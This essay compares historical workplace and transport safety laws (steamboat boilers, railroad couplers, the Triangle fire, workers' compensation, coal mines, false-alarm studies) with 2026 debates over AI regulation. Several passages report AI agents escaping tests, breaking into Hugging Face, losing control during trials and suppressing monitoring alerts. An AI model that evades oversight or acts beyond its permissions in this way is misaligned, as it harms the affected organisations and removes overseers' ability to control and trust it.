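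Newsom is the best example of a doubter who changed his mind because of evidence. When he revived parts of S.B. 1047 in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped their tests, he also wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Kuang. On December 1 he announced a further order to let agencies start preparing for laws that he thinks could pass within a few months (Wolffe (2026), *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). If they do, roughly a year will have passed since OpenAI's staff first saw the agents' message board. That is very fast compared with the responses to phosphorus and asbestos, but the delay was acceptable only because the break-in did limited damage.

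The incident was useful because it was a near miss for a larger harm. Tests can supply the same kind of warning, so people who ask for proof could say in advance which test result, short of a disaster, would change their minds. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests some candidates. He expects AI to stay mostly governable but thinks that a sharper break is possible, and he offers five tests for telling the difference:

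- whether simple trends still predict how well models perform
- whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight
- whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm
- whether shortages of computing power, energy and data still limit progress
- whether schools, labor markets and the law adapt within years, or are overwhelmed within months

Not all of these tests would give a warning in time. If AI overwhelms the labor market within months, that test would fail only as the harm occurred. Nobody can run the test about audits and incident reports until someone requires them or companies volunteer them. The self-improvement test might well give a warning in time, but the companies building the systems would see the result first.

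### Who holds the data

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes became hostile and threatened users. It could not act on the threats, so nobody was in danger, but Microsoft had a rare chance to tell other developers which technical and management decisions had led to this behavior. According to Casper and colleagues, the company fixed the problems but never published a report.

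Companies also have a legal reason not to put possible dangers in writing. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that describes an engineer emailing a supervisor about a possible danger in a design. The guide warns that the email may later hurt the company in court. A developer that heeds this warning will have little evidence of danger in its files, whether or not its product is dangerous. Proof of harm may therefore be missing partly because no rule requires companies to keep records.

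The outside investigation of the July break-in depended on OpenAI's cooperation, whereas European regulators had a formal role. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, says OpenAI also reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, and contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be badly equipped for such events. The article's subtitle, "If We're Lucky", suggests doubt about the European reporting duty too.

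A company that shares no data may have found nothing, or it may be withholding what it found, perhaps only to avoid embarrassment. Lawmakers cannot tell which from outside. This weakens any argument based on the absence of published evidence, whether the argument is reassuring or alarming.

### Limiting a technology and requiring disclosure

Casper and colleagues reply to the demand for proof by separating two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to keep records. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because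 the rule would produce the missing evidence.

They list fifteen such rules. For instance, developers would have to register their most capable models with the government, assess the risks and have outsiders do so too, report incidents, and document whether they can shut a model down. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had one of the fifteen in place nationally (a government AI institute), while the EU had nine and parts of five more.

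A group led by Rishi Bommasani had already taken a position between theirs and Newsom's. In the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, they asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies, along with more testing, monitoring and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues say that the article's goals are too vague to act on and that it gave regulators no particular role in collecting the evidence. They also found that five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had undisclosed ties to AI companies. The five should have disclosed those ties, but this doesn't make the article's standard of evidence wrong.

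The gap has since narrowed. In 2025 Bommasani and nineteen co-authors argued in *Science* for policies that generate evidence as well as respond to it. Narayanan signed both articles, and the essay he wrote with Kapoor also prioritizes reducing uncertainty. He disagrees with Casper and colleagues mostly about how dangerous AI is likely to become, and much less about whether governments should find out.

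A limit on new models needs more proof of danger than a disclosure rule does, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten developers each spend $10 million a year on disclosure, and this makes a $100 billion disaster 5 percent less likely because somebody notices the danger in time. The rule pays for itself if the chance of that disaster is above 2 percent a year. Now suppose a limit on new models costs the economy $20 billion a year in lost benefits and halves the risk. The limit pays for itself only if the chance is above 40 percent a year.

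If the disaster would cost ten times as much, the thresholds fall to 0.2 percent for the disclosure rule and 4 percent for the limit. It is fair to distrust such arithmetic, because one can always imagine a disaster large enough to justify any rule. But the limit still requires a probability twenty times as high as the disclosure rule does. In the benzene case, Justice Stevens drew a similar line between lowering the legal limit and merely ordering air monitoring.

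By this standard, Newsom asked for too much evidence in 2024. Most of S.B. 1047's requirements, such as testing, audits and incident reports, were process regulation. The requirement that developers be able to shut a model down went further, but it would have cost little until someone had to shut one down.

Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the downside of process rules negligible. They are thinking of registration, where the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. Outside risk assessments cost much more, and companies can also overwhelm regulators with documents that nobody reads. Cochrane's fear of censorship is a serious objection to requiring approval before release, but it hardly applies to a duty to report break-ins.

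Some companies worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers. That is a good answer in principle, but the evidence that moved Newsom did not depend on California's disclosure law. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the break-in, and OpenAI, the developer, published its own account. If both had been less forthcoming, Newsom might have had nothing to react to.

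A disclosure rule also doesn't prevent harm by itself, because someone has to read the reports, understand them and have the power to act. LawAI assumes that governments will need years to build the ability to oversee transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects would rival those of the industrial revolution. If so, a government that waits for proof before starting that work could get the proof before it is able to use it.

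California's legislature will soon have to apply these different standards of proof. According to Wolffe, Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. The case for evaluations is already strong, but a limit on the pace of development needs much better evidence, some of which McNerney's evaluations might provide.

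## What ended the resistance: evidence, disasters, liability and politics

Employers argued that careless workers caused accidents or that a rule would ruin the trade. Evidence largely ended the disputes over phosphorus matches and asbestos, where few people outside the companies knew how many workers were ill. Once somebody counted them, legislatures acted. Evidence mostly did not end disputes over accidents, which everyone in a mill town could see. By 1855 the inspectors had better evidence than the owners about hooks and casing, but a year later the owners got the law rewritten. Eastman's 1910 count did not stop the National Association of Manufacturers from blaming workers for most accidents about sixty years later.

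Opponents kept making the same arguments after the laws passed, so something other than refutation must have got the laws passed. The most likely causes are official statistics and inspection, disasters, the rising cost of liability, and organized labor with its political allies. These often worked together, so their effects are hard to separate, but the cases differ enough for a rough judgment.

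### Railroad statistics and the Safety Appliance Act

American brakemen used to join freight cars by standing between them and guiding an iron link into a socket as the cars came together. Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873, and an Iowa farmer named Lorenzo Coffin began campaigning for safer equipment the next year. The federal government started collecting national accident figures in the late 1880s. In 1889 President Benjamin Harrison told Congress that railroad work had killed more than 2,000 employees in a year and injured more than 20,000, a danger "as great as that of a soldier in time of war". The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers and power brakes, and regulators extended its deadline from 1898 to 1900.

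This is probably the best example of statistics helping to end resistance. The numbers showed one large hazard, and a remedy was already on sale. But the railroad unions also lobbied for the Act, and the companies had less reason to fight than mill owners did. An automatic coupler works properly only if both cars have one. If half of all cars had them and cars met at random, only a quarter of couplings would be automatic. A company that converted its own cars got little benefit until the other lines converted theirs, so a common deadline helped all the companies.

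Official figures could also help employers. In *The Irony of Reform*, the economist Fishback (2006) notes that studies from the 1890s and early 1900s often blamed workers for a very large share of accidents, which made it harder for injured workers to win in court. Fishback thinks Eastman's book changed this, and that more injured workers would probably have received money even if the law had stayed the same.

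### Three steamboat laws

Disasters can produce laws quickly, but the laws may not work. On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded just after it left the shore at Cincinnati, and about 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety act 73 days later.

The 1838 Act provided for inspectors, but *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* explains why this was not enough. Federal district judges had to appoint people who understood steamboats but had no financial interest in building them. Few people qualified, because most who understood boilers made their living from them, and the judges were poorly placed to assess candidates. The Act required "suitable" lifeboats and safe boilers without defining either, and nobody supervised the inspectors, so each one decided what was safe.

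In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson River after racing a rival boat. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. An inspector had probably approved those two lifeboats. Congress passed a second, more detailed act 33 days later. It specified which materials a boiler could contain, how to test it with water pressure and how many lifeboats to carry, and it required pilots and engineers to have licenses. But local officials still enforced the law. In April 1865 the *Sultana* blew up near Memphis with a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people on board, most of them Union soldiers coming home from Confederate prison camps. Over 1,700 probably died. The boiler already violated the 1852 Act, so the wording of the law was no longer the main problem. In 1871 Congress created a national Steamboat Inspection Service, which set uniform qualifications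 for inspectors and could limit the number of passengers.

The number of deaths alone doesn't determine whether a disaster leads to a law. The *Sultana* was the deadliest wreck but had the slowest response. Most of its dead were ordinary soldiers, and the newspapers were full of Lincoln's murder, which had happened two weeks earlier. The *Henry Clay* burned near New York City with many wealthy people aboard, which may be why it became a national scandal.

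### The Triangle fire and the commission that followed

On March 25, 1911, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory, on the top floors of a New York building, killed 146 garment workers. Many survivors said that a stairway door was locked, which was already illegal. The building should have had another staircase. In 1900 an inspector let the architects leave it out because they promised that the fire escape would reach the ground, but it stopped at the second floor. Shortly before the fire, a state inspector reported that the fire escape was inadequate. By then the state's factory inspectors believed that the courts had put fire escapes outside their authority, and the report went to the city's building department, which had 47 inspectors for 50,000 buildings.

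New York therefore had warnings and rules before the fire, but far too few inspectors. Afterwards, the legislature created a Factory Investigating Commission led by two Democrats, Robert Wagner and Al Smith. Its members included Samuel Gompers, the country's most prominent union leader. The commission's staff visited more than 1,800 workplaces in the first year, and its proposals led to more than thirty laws on fire drills, sprinklers, exits, working hours and other subjects.

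The fire made the reforms possible, but it does not explain why they went so far beyond fire safety. Garment workers had already organized, and about 20,000 of them, including Triangle employees, had gone on strike in the winter of 1909, partly over safety. Wagner and Smith belonged to Tammany Hall, the Democratic machine that ran the city and needed the votes of those workers' families. The commission gave them a way to turn public anger into a program of reform.

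Enforcement improved less than the laws did. The state's labor budget quadrupled between 1911 and 1915, but Fishback calculates that it still came to only 69 cents per manufacturing worker, of which probably no more than half went to inspection. In February 1916 a *New York Times* editorial complained that inspectors had found 3,711 violations of the new stairway rules, but only 246 owners had complied and the state had started just two prosecutions. In 1913 Max Blanck, one of Triangle's owners, was caught with a locked door at another factory and fined $20.

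### Why employers came to support workers' compensation

Workers' compensation is the clearest case of resistance ending because employers changed their minds. From the 1890s on, state legislatures and courts weakened the three defenses Eastman described, and employers began to worry about unpredictable juries.

Washington State shows how this happened. In 1902 its supreme court ruled that workers who reported a broken machine and were told to go back to it had not accepted the risk. Employers feared losing the accepted-risk defense altogether, so in 1903 they helped pass a factory inspection law that let inspectors certify workplaces as safe. They hoped a certificate would protect them in court, and in some lower courts it did. The supreme court then held that a missing guard was negligence whether or not the factory had a certificate. In 1905 the employers got the legislature to require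 only a "reasonable" guard instead of a "proper" one. The court eventually nullified that change too, reasoning that a machine that caused an accident must have lacked the necessary guard. In 1911 Washington adopted workers' compensation.

An invented example shows why an employer might prefer the new system. Suppose a firm has 100 serious injuries a year. Under the old rules, 15 workers collect $3,000 each and the firm spends $15,000 on lawyers, so it pays $60,000, or much more in a year when a jury makes a large award. Under workers' compensation, all 100 workers collect $700 each, which comes to $70,000. If the firm's total wages then fall by $15,000 because the jobs come with insurance, its net cost is $55,000, and it knows the amount in advance.

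Fishback and his colleague Shawn Kantor found that something like this happened. Employers passed much of the cost of insurance on to nonunion workers, but not union members, through lower wages. Even the workers whose wages fell were generally better off, because they were better insured. Insurers gained business. States with larger firms, stronger unions or more active reform groups adopted the laws earlier. Some trial lawyers, who had taken 25 to 40 percent of what their clients won, opposed the laws.

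Consensus among these groups was not always enough. New York's highest court struck down the state's first compulsory law on March 24, 1911, the day before the Triangle fire, and voters had to amend the state constitution before the legislature could pass another.

Liability did more than statistics or disasters to end employers' resistance, rather than just help pass laws over their objections. It made workers' compensation attractive to employers, who accepted it partly because it limited what they paid. Compensation covered at most two-thirds of lost wages and nothing for pain. It did little to make employers accept other rules. The National Association of Manufacturers supported workers' compensation by 1911 but opposed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in the 1960s.

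### Did large employers subvert the laws?

If employers could shape workers' compensation to suit themselves, they may have done the same to safety rules. Fishback tests this by comparing American states between 1869 and 1930. He considers whether reformers imposed the laws on large employers, whether large employers obstructed the laws, or whether large employers welcomed rules they already followed in order to raise their smaller rivals' costs, a form of regulatory capture.

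If large employers obstructed safety laws, states with larger employers should have adopted them later, passed fewer rules and spent less on inspection. If large employers supported the laws to raise their rivals' costs, those states should have done the opposite on all three counts. If reformers imposed the laws, those states should also have adopted earlier and broader laws, though the effect on inspection budgets is uncertain. Fishback measured employer size by the average number of workers per factory or mine and controlled for union strength, industry size and whether a state was in the South.

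| | Manufacturing | Coal mining |
|---|---|---|
| When states adopted a law | Earlier where factories were larger | No link with mine size; earlier where there were more union branches |
| How many rules the law had | Not tested | Slightly fewer where mines were larger |
| Inspection budget | Not tested | Lower where mines were larger |

In manufacturing, one additional worker per factory was associated with a 5.3 percent higher chance that a state would introduce factory inspectors in any given year. This is evidence against obstruction, but it can't distinguish between the other two explanations because Fishback did not have complete data on manufacturing rules and budgets. The result is also only moderately reliable, since it is significant at the 10 percent level.

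Coal operators look much more obstructive. An increase of one standard deviation in mine size (about 36 workers per mine) was associated with 64 cents less inspection spending per miner, in 1967 dollars, when most states had spent under $2 in 1902. Fishback concedes that large mines may simply have been cheaper to inspect per worker, but the historical record supports his interpretation that operators were obstructive. Operators dominated the committee that wrote Colorado's 1913 law. West Virginia's governor said in 1919 that mine inspectors earned less than "men who drive mules". The authorities mostly prosecuted miners, who were the defendants in 392 of the 489 cases in Pennsylvania between 1908 and 1911 and 159 of the 163 in West Virginia in 1910.

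The competence argument had in effect become part of the law, and it was not entirely wrong. Only three of the coal rules Fishback studied measurably reduced accidents, and all three at least partly controlled what miners did. They required foremen to visit workplaces more often, banned the more dangerous explosives, and barred miners from riding on coal cars.

Fishback also measured whether large mine accidents led to broader laws or bigger budgets, and found a small and statistically insignificant effect. This is a useful check on historians' accounts, which tend to cover the explosions that changed the law and leave out the others. West Virginia revised its mining law in 1907, with the operators' help, after a series of explosions. After two more explosions, the legislature rejected every change the state's chief mine inspector proposed.

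### Farmington, 1968

The deadliest American mine explosion killed 362 men and boys at Monongah, West Virginia, in December 1907. Congress responded by creating a Bureau of Mines that could study accidents but not regulate mines. On November 20, 1968, an explosion at a mine near Farmington, in the same county, killed 78 men, and Congress passed a far stronger law within thirteen months.

Television helped, since people across the country watched the smoke and the waiting families. The miners' campaign afterward mattered at least as much. In February 1969 some 40,000 West Virginia miners went on strike to demand compensation for black lung, the disease caused by coal dust. Their leaders had not called the strike, and the union's president had praised the mine company's safety record shortly after the explosion. Doctors, widows and a few members of Congress worked with the strikers instead.

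The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of December 1969 required four inspections a year of every underground mine and fines for violations. It also limited dust and paid benefits to miners with black lung, though neither measure would have prevented the explosion. President Nixon hesitated over the cost of the benefits, and some miners walked out again before he signed. Coal mining deaths fell from 311 in 1968 to 133 in 1980, although the industry had almost twice as many workers by then. Part of the fall came from a shift to surface mining, which is safer.

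The table gives the delays in these cases. The choice of first warning is partly arbitrary, because people had usually complained before anyone in authority took notice.

| Hazard | Early warning | Binding rule | Years between | Effective enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1824, congressional inquiry | 1838 | 14 | 1871 |
| Railroad couplers | 1874, Coffin's campaign | 1893 | 19 | 1900 |
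| New York factory fires | 1900, missing staircase | 1912–13 | 12–13 | Still weak in 1916 |
| Coal mine explosions (federal rules) | 1907, Monongah | 1952, limited; 1969, full | 45; 62 | 1970s |

Disasters seem to have determined when a law passed more than whether it worked. The laws that worked had supporters who kept pressing after newspapers stopped covering the issue, usually a union, an official with a budget, or a company that stood to gain. Statistics helped these supporters choose the right remedy, as with couplers, but rarely created the pressure to act. The most durable change came when resistance became expensive, as it did for employers facing juries after 1900.

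### California's suit against OpenAI

Lawsuits are now the most active of these forces in AI. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, less than seven weeks after he subpoenaed the company. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and under public nuisance, the doctrine that covers interference with rights a whole community shares.

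Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested this claim, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. If the claim is right, the subpoena produced evidence that the public had not received from OpenAI's own reports or through the state's disclosure law. The asbestos companies' letters came out in the same way, but only after some forty years.

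OpenAI's spokesman answered that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also describes how Bonta uses some of the company's own publications against it. OpenAI had reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. This is a drawback of relying on liability. A company that publishes its failures gives prosecutors material to use against it, so other companies may publish less unless the law requires them to.

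The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, a small sum for OpenAI, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled Californians. Public nuisance suits are also slow to settle. Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, other California governments joined, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

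Other suits concern ordinary users. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company suppressed internal warnings about ChatGPT's dangers (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). By November at least eight states had sued over harm to children and vulnerable adults. If these suits succeed, AI companies could be in a position like that of employers around 1905, facing unpredictable juries and fifty different sets of rules. They would then have good reason to want a single federal standard and, as employers did, to ask for limits on their liability.

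### Inspectors, insurers and whistleblowers

Incident reports, which three states and the EU now require, are the closest thing AI has to the railroad figures, but so far they are less useful. The railroads could report deaths per thousand trainmen, while AI companies report incidents without saying how many tests or agents they came from. If reports double, outsiders can't tell whether AI has become more dangerous or companies are running twice as many agents.

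Illinois will need independent auditors from 2028, and it could have the same difficulty finding them as the judges of 1838 did. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or own shares in one. The state will have to decide how much financial interest disqualifies an auditor, and a strict limit may leave hardly anyone eligible.

After 1911 insurers charged large firms less if they had fewer injuries, but many liability insurers are now looking for ways to exclude AI from coverage. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to business policies. An exclusion shows a company that the risk is hard to price, but not how to reduce it.

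S.B. 53 protects whistleblowers, and several employees have left AI companies and spoken publicly. But AI researchers have no union to keep pressing a concern when one of them is ignored.

### Voters and the November 2026 elections

Public opinion has turned against parts of the AI industry, mostly over data centers. A Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). On November 3, voters sided against developers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. People dislike data centers for reasons such as electricity bills, water use and noise, so these votes are weak evidence that the public wants AI models tested.

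Polls differ on how much AI mattered to the congressional elections. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes a Republican pollster who found that only one percent named AI as what drove their vote. Both findings can be true, since someone may care about AI and still vote on prices. The pollster's respondents also put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies.

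Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that Leading the Future, an industry network funded by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Two other groups campaigned against eleven industry-friendly candidates, all of whom lost. But most of those candidates were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in that election, so many would have lost anyway. Newsweek's finding that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters" is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't include how many of the winners were boosters.

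Organized labor plays a smaller part in this than it did in coal or the garment trade. Two teachers' unions help to fund one of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, along with employees of AI companies. In May a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations pressed Bonta to reopen the agreement that had let OpenAI become a for-profit company, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). These groups have members and money, but they can't yet stop the industry by staying home from work, as 40,000 miners could.

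The industry is also divided. Fishback thought coal operators resisted so effectively partly because the laws singled out one industry whose large firms were already organized, which describes frontier AI fairly well. But Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, a network that supports binding rules, while Brockman funded the other side. A skeptic could say that Anthropic wants to raise its rivals' costs, but laws like S.B. 53 exempt small developers from their heavier duties, so that motive is less plausible for small rivals than for large ones.

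Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, and Scott Wiener, who wrote S.B. 1047, won a House seat with Public First's support. A federal law would still need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which would require many Republican votes. Public First also supported Republicans who favor AI safety rules, but most of them lost.

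## How much a recurring argument can predict

Mill owners who predicted that casing the shafts would burn their mills down were wrong, and so were the companies that denied phosphorus or asbestos was killing their workers. Opponents of AI safety laws now make arguments of the same kind, but this does not by itself show that they are wrong too. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, a blog post from May 2026, comes close to concluding that they are. American carmakers called each new safety requirement premature, from seatbelts to airbags, and deaths fell after each one. The maker of thalidomide repeatedly pressed an American official to approve the drug, which injured at least 10,000 children in the countries that allowed it. The author writes that technology companies that object to regulation are making "a very old argument", and that because it "has been wrong before", they should have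 to explain why this time is different.

*Law Proofing the Future*, an article from January 2026, uses history in the same way to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws protect established firms and suppress experiments. It recommends doing less and relying on the common law.

An argument that was false in nine disputes can be true in the tenth, because the danger of a dust or an AI model doesn't depend on what its owner says about it. Judging claims by their source fails for the same reason. Yampolskiy lists, among the weakest arguments of AI risk skeptics, the claim that researchers who worry are uneducated or crazy and must therefore be wrong. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) cites a claim that the whole field of AI existential risk is a case of "luddite cognitive bias".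 A skeptic's job at an AI company is a better reason for suspicion, but only a reason to check the skeptic's claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) avoids the problem by reconstructing three common arguments and assessing them without regard to who made them.

### Why the famous cases involved real hazards

People remember the cases in which a company denied a danger and workers died, but hardly anyone writes the history of a chemical that was as harmless as its maker said. Every hazard in Third Bit's post was real, as were the four diseases caused by phosphorus, radium, lead and asbestos. A list like this would look the same whether companies' denials were wrong nine times in ten or one time in ten.

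The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects cases in which governments ignored signs of harm. While preparing the first volume, its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. False alarms may be rare, or people may forget them faster than real harms.

The evidence that industry inflates its cost forecasts is less affected by this bias, because it covers whole groups of rules, including some that cost more than expected. But it doesn't show whether an AI company's model is safe.

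### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, Hirschman (1988) named three objections that recur whenever people oppose a reform. He found them in attacks on the French Revolution's declaration of rights, on the extension of the vote and on the welfare state. The perversity thesis, which opponents of strap-hooks relied on, is that a reform backfires. The futility thesis is that the reform will change nothing that matters. The jeopardy thesis is that its drawbacks are too great, especially the danger to something society has already achieved.

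All three arguments have appeared in the AI debate. Ng argued that S.B. 1047, a safety bill, would discourage open research and safety work, which is a perversity argument. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told a Senate hearing that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", a futility argument that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found common among industry witnesses. Dally was right that nobody can recall published algorithms, but training the largest models takes huge numbers of the chips that NVIDIA sells, and governments can control those. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law professor John McGinnis's jeopardy argument that regulation would obstruct progress that "delivers extraordinary benefits".

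Hirschman's scheme covers three of the employers' four arguments. The cost argument is a form of jeopardy, and the competence and common-sense arguments both imply that a rule would be futile. The unproven-harm argument does not fit, because Hirschman was describing people who accept a reform's goal, at least in public, and attack the means. Someone who denies that a hazard exists disputes the need for any reform.

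In his 1991 book, Hirschman hoped to create "some presumption" that such reasoning is often faulty, since people apply it almost routinely to very different situations. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein agrees that the three objections are often speculation without evidence, but adds that they are sometimes correct. His examples are mostly "nudges", measures that steer people without forcing them, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. His admission that some nudges backfire is more convincing because he is a leading advocate of them.

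Automatic pension enrollment may reduce total savings even as it raises participation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 workers would join a plan on their own and save 7 percent of their pay. With automatic enrollment, 90 join, but all of them stay at the default rate of 3 percent. Participation rises by half, while total savings fall by more than a third. Two critics whom Sunstein cites argue that automatic enrollment has often had this effect.

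Sunstein recommends testing each objection. When critics call a reform futile, they often mean only that its effect is small compared with the problem. An antismoking measure that prevented 1,000 deaths a year would barely change the American total of about 480,000, but at $10 million per life it would be worth $10 billion a year. Sunstein also warns against assuming that a reform is good because companies dislike it, or bad because they like it.

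In a later essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman told reformers to take the three objections seriously, because opponents are good at spotting a proposal's real dangers. He also described stock arguments that reformers themselves use, such as that history is on their side or that disaster will follow unless a government acts at once. He thought the threat of disaster was the one they could most easily give up. Many warnings about AI take this form. That doesn't make them false, but supporters of AI laws can't dismiss their opponents' arguments for being familiar while excusing their own.

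*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) finds old mistakes in proposals to regulate AI, including what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "free lunch" fallacy, in which a reformer overlooks the remedy's drawbacks. Its example is a Chinese rule on generative AI that set an unattainable standard, and as a result users could not get the answers they wanted from chatbots.

### The Red Flag Acts, 1865 to 1896

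Objections to a safety law can be justified, as they were for Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. The Act applied to every self-propelled vehicle on a public road. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, each vehicle needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, and violators could be fined up to £10.

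Steam traction engines were a real danger. They weighed up to fourteen tons, and one MP described machines nine feet wide on lanes twelve feet wide. Sir George Grey, who had been Home Secretary when Parliament rewrote the fencing duty, told the Commons that there had already been fatal accidents. But railway companies and the operators of horse-drawn carriages also lobbied for strict limits on their new competitor, so in this case established businesses wanted the safety rule.

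An MP named Ayrton objected that slow engines would block traffic, and that in London ten miles an hour might be better than two. This perversity argument was reasonable even in 1865. It became stronger in the 1880s and 1890s, when engineers were building cars that weighed about a ton and the law still treated them like fourteen-ton engines. In 1896 Parliament abolished the flag requirement and raised the limit to fourteen miles an hour.

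The Acts probably slowed British firms in the last ten years or so before repeal, when there were light cars to sell, but there are reasons to doubt the common claim that they cost Britain its early lead in car-making. The law review note repeats that claim but explicitly doesn't try to prove it. Germans introduced the petrol-engined car in the 1880s, and the French and American industries were growing too.

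The Red Flag Acts were badly designed, but the traction engines they regulated were hazardous in 1865. The Acts are therefore good evidence for reviewing safety laws as technology changes, but not an example of an imaginary hazard.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a later volume of the European Environment Agency's project. They counted a case only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist.

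A literature search and interviews with experts turned up 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books and articles critical of regulation. Each case was then checked against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, or by national agencies or scientific journals if there was no international review.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
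|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Somebody raised an alarm, but no government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were the warning label the United States put on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, its long reluctance to allow irradiated food, a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976.

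The swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do. Early in 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, at an initial cost of $135 million. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when officials stopped the program after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated, and fewer than one in a million of the rest.

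Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision was reasonable given what officials knew at the time, which seems right. They also conclude from their review that fear of false alarms "is misplaced". Their count is too weak to support that conclusion, although it is awkward for the critics, who picked the 88 cases themselves.

One problem is that a case counts as a false alarm only if a government acted on it. This makes sense for judging regulators, but a company that calls a hazard imaginary is right or wrong whether or not anyone passes a rule. The MMR vaccine does not cause autism, for example, so people who dismissed that scare were right. The 4 false alarms that led to government action and the 28 cases in the "real" group give a false-alarm rate of 12.5 percent. Adding the 11 unregulated alarms would raise the rate to 35 percent (15 of 43) if all of them were baseless, which is doubtful.

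The 32 undecided cases could shift the figure much further. It is very hard to show that something is harmless, so a harmless product can stay in the undecided group for decades. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had by then classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Hansen and Tickner admit that their sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might count differently.

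The review also suggests that false alarms are few partly because regulators try hard to avoid them, which makes regulators slow to act on real dangers. A government that acted on weaker evidence would probably raise more false alarms, so the four in this review are a poor guide to how many a more cautious AI policy would produce.

### What a denial is worth

A denial is informative only to the extent that companies deny real and imaginary hazards at different rates. Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 suspected hazards are real, or 30 percent. If industry denies 95 percent of the real hazards (285) and 90 percent of the 700 imaginary ones (630), then 285 of the 915 denied hazards are real, or about 31 percent. A denial therefore barely changes the initial estimate of 30 percent.

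The example also shows how selective memory can mislead. If books on industrial disasters describe only the 285 real hazards that companies denied, their readers will conclude that denials are always false. In this invented example, the companies' denials were correct 630 times out of 915, or 69 percent of the time.

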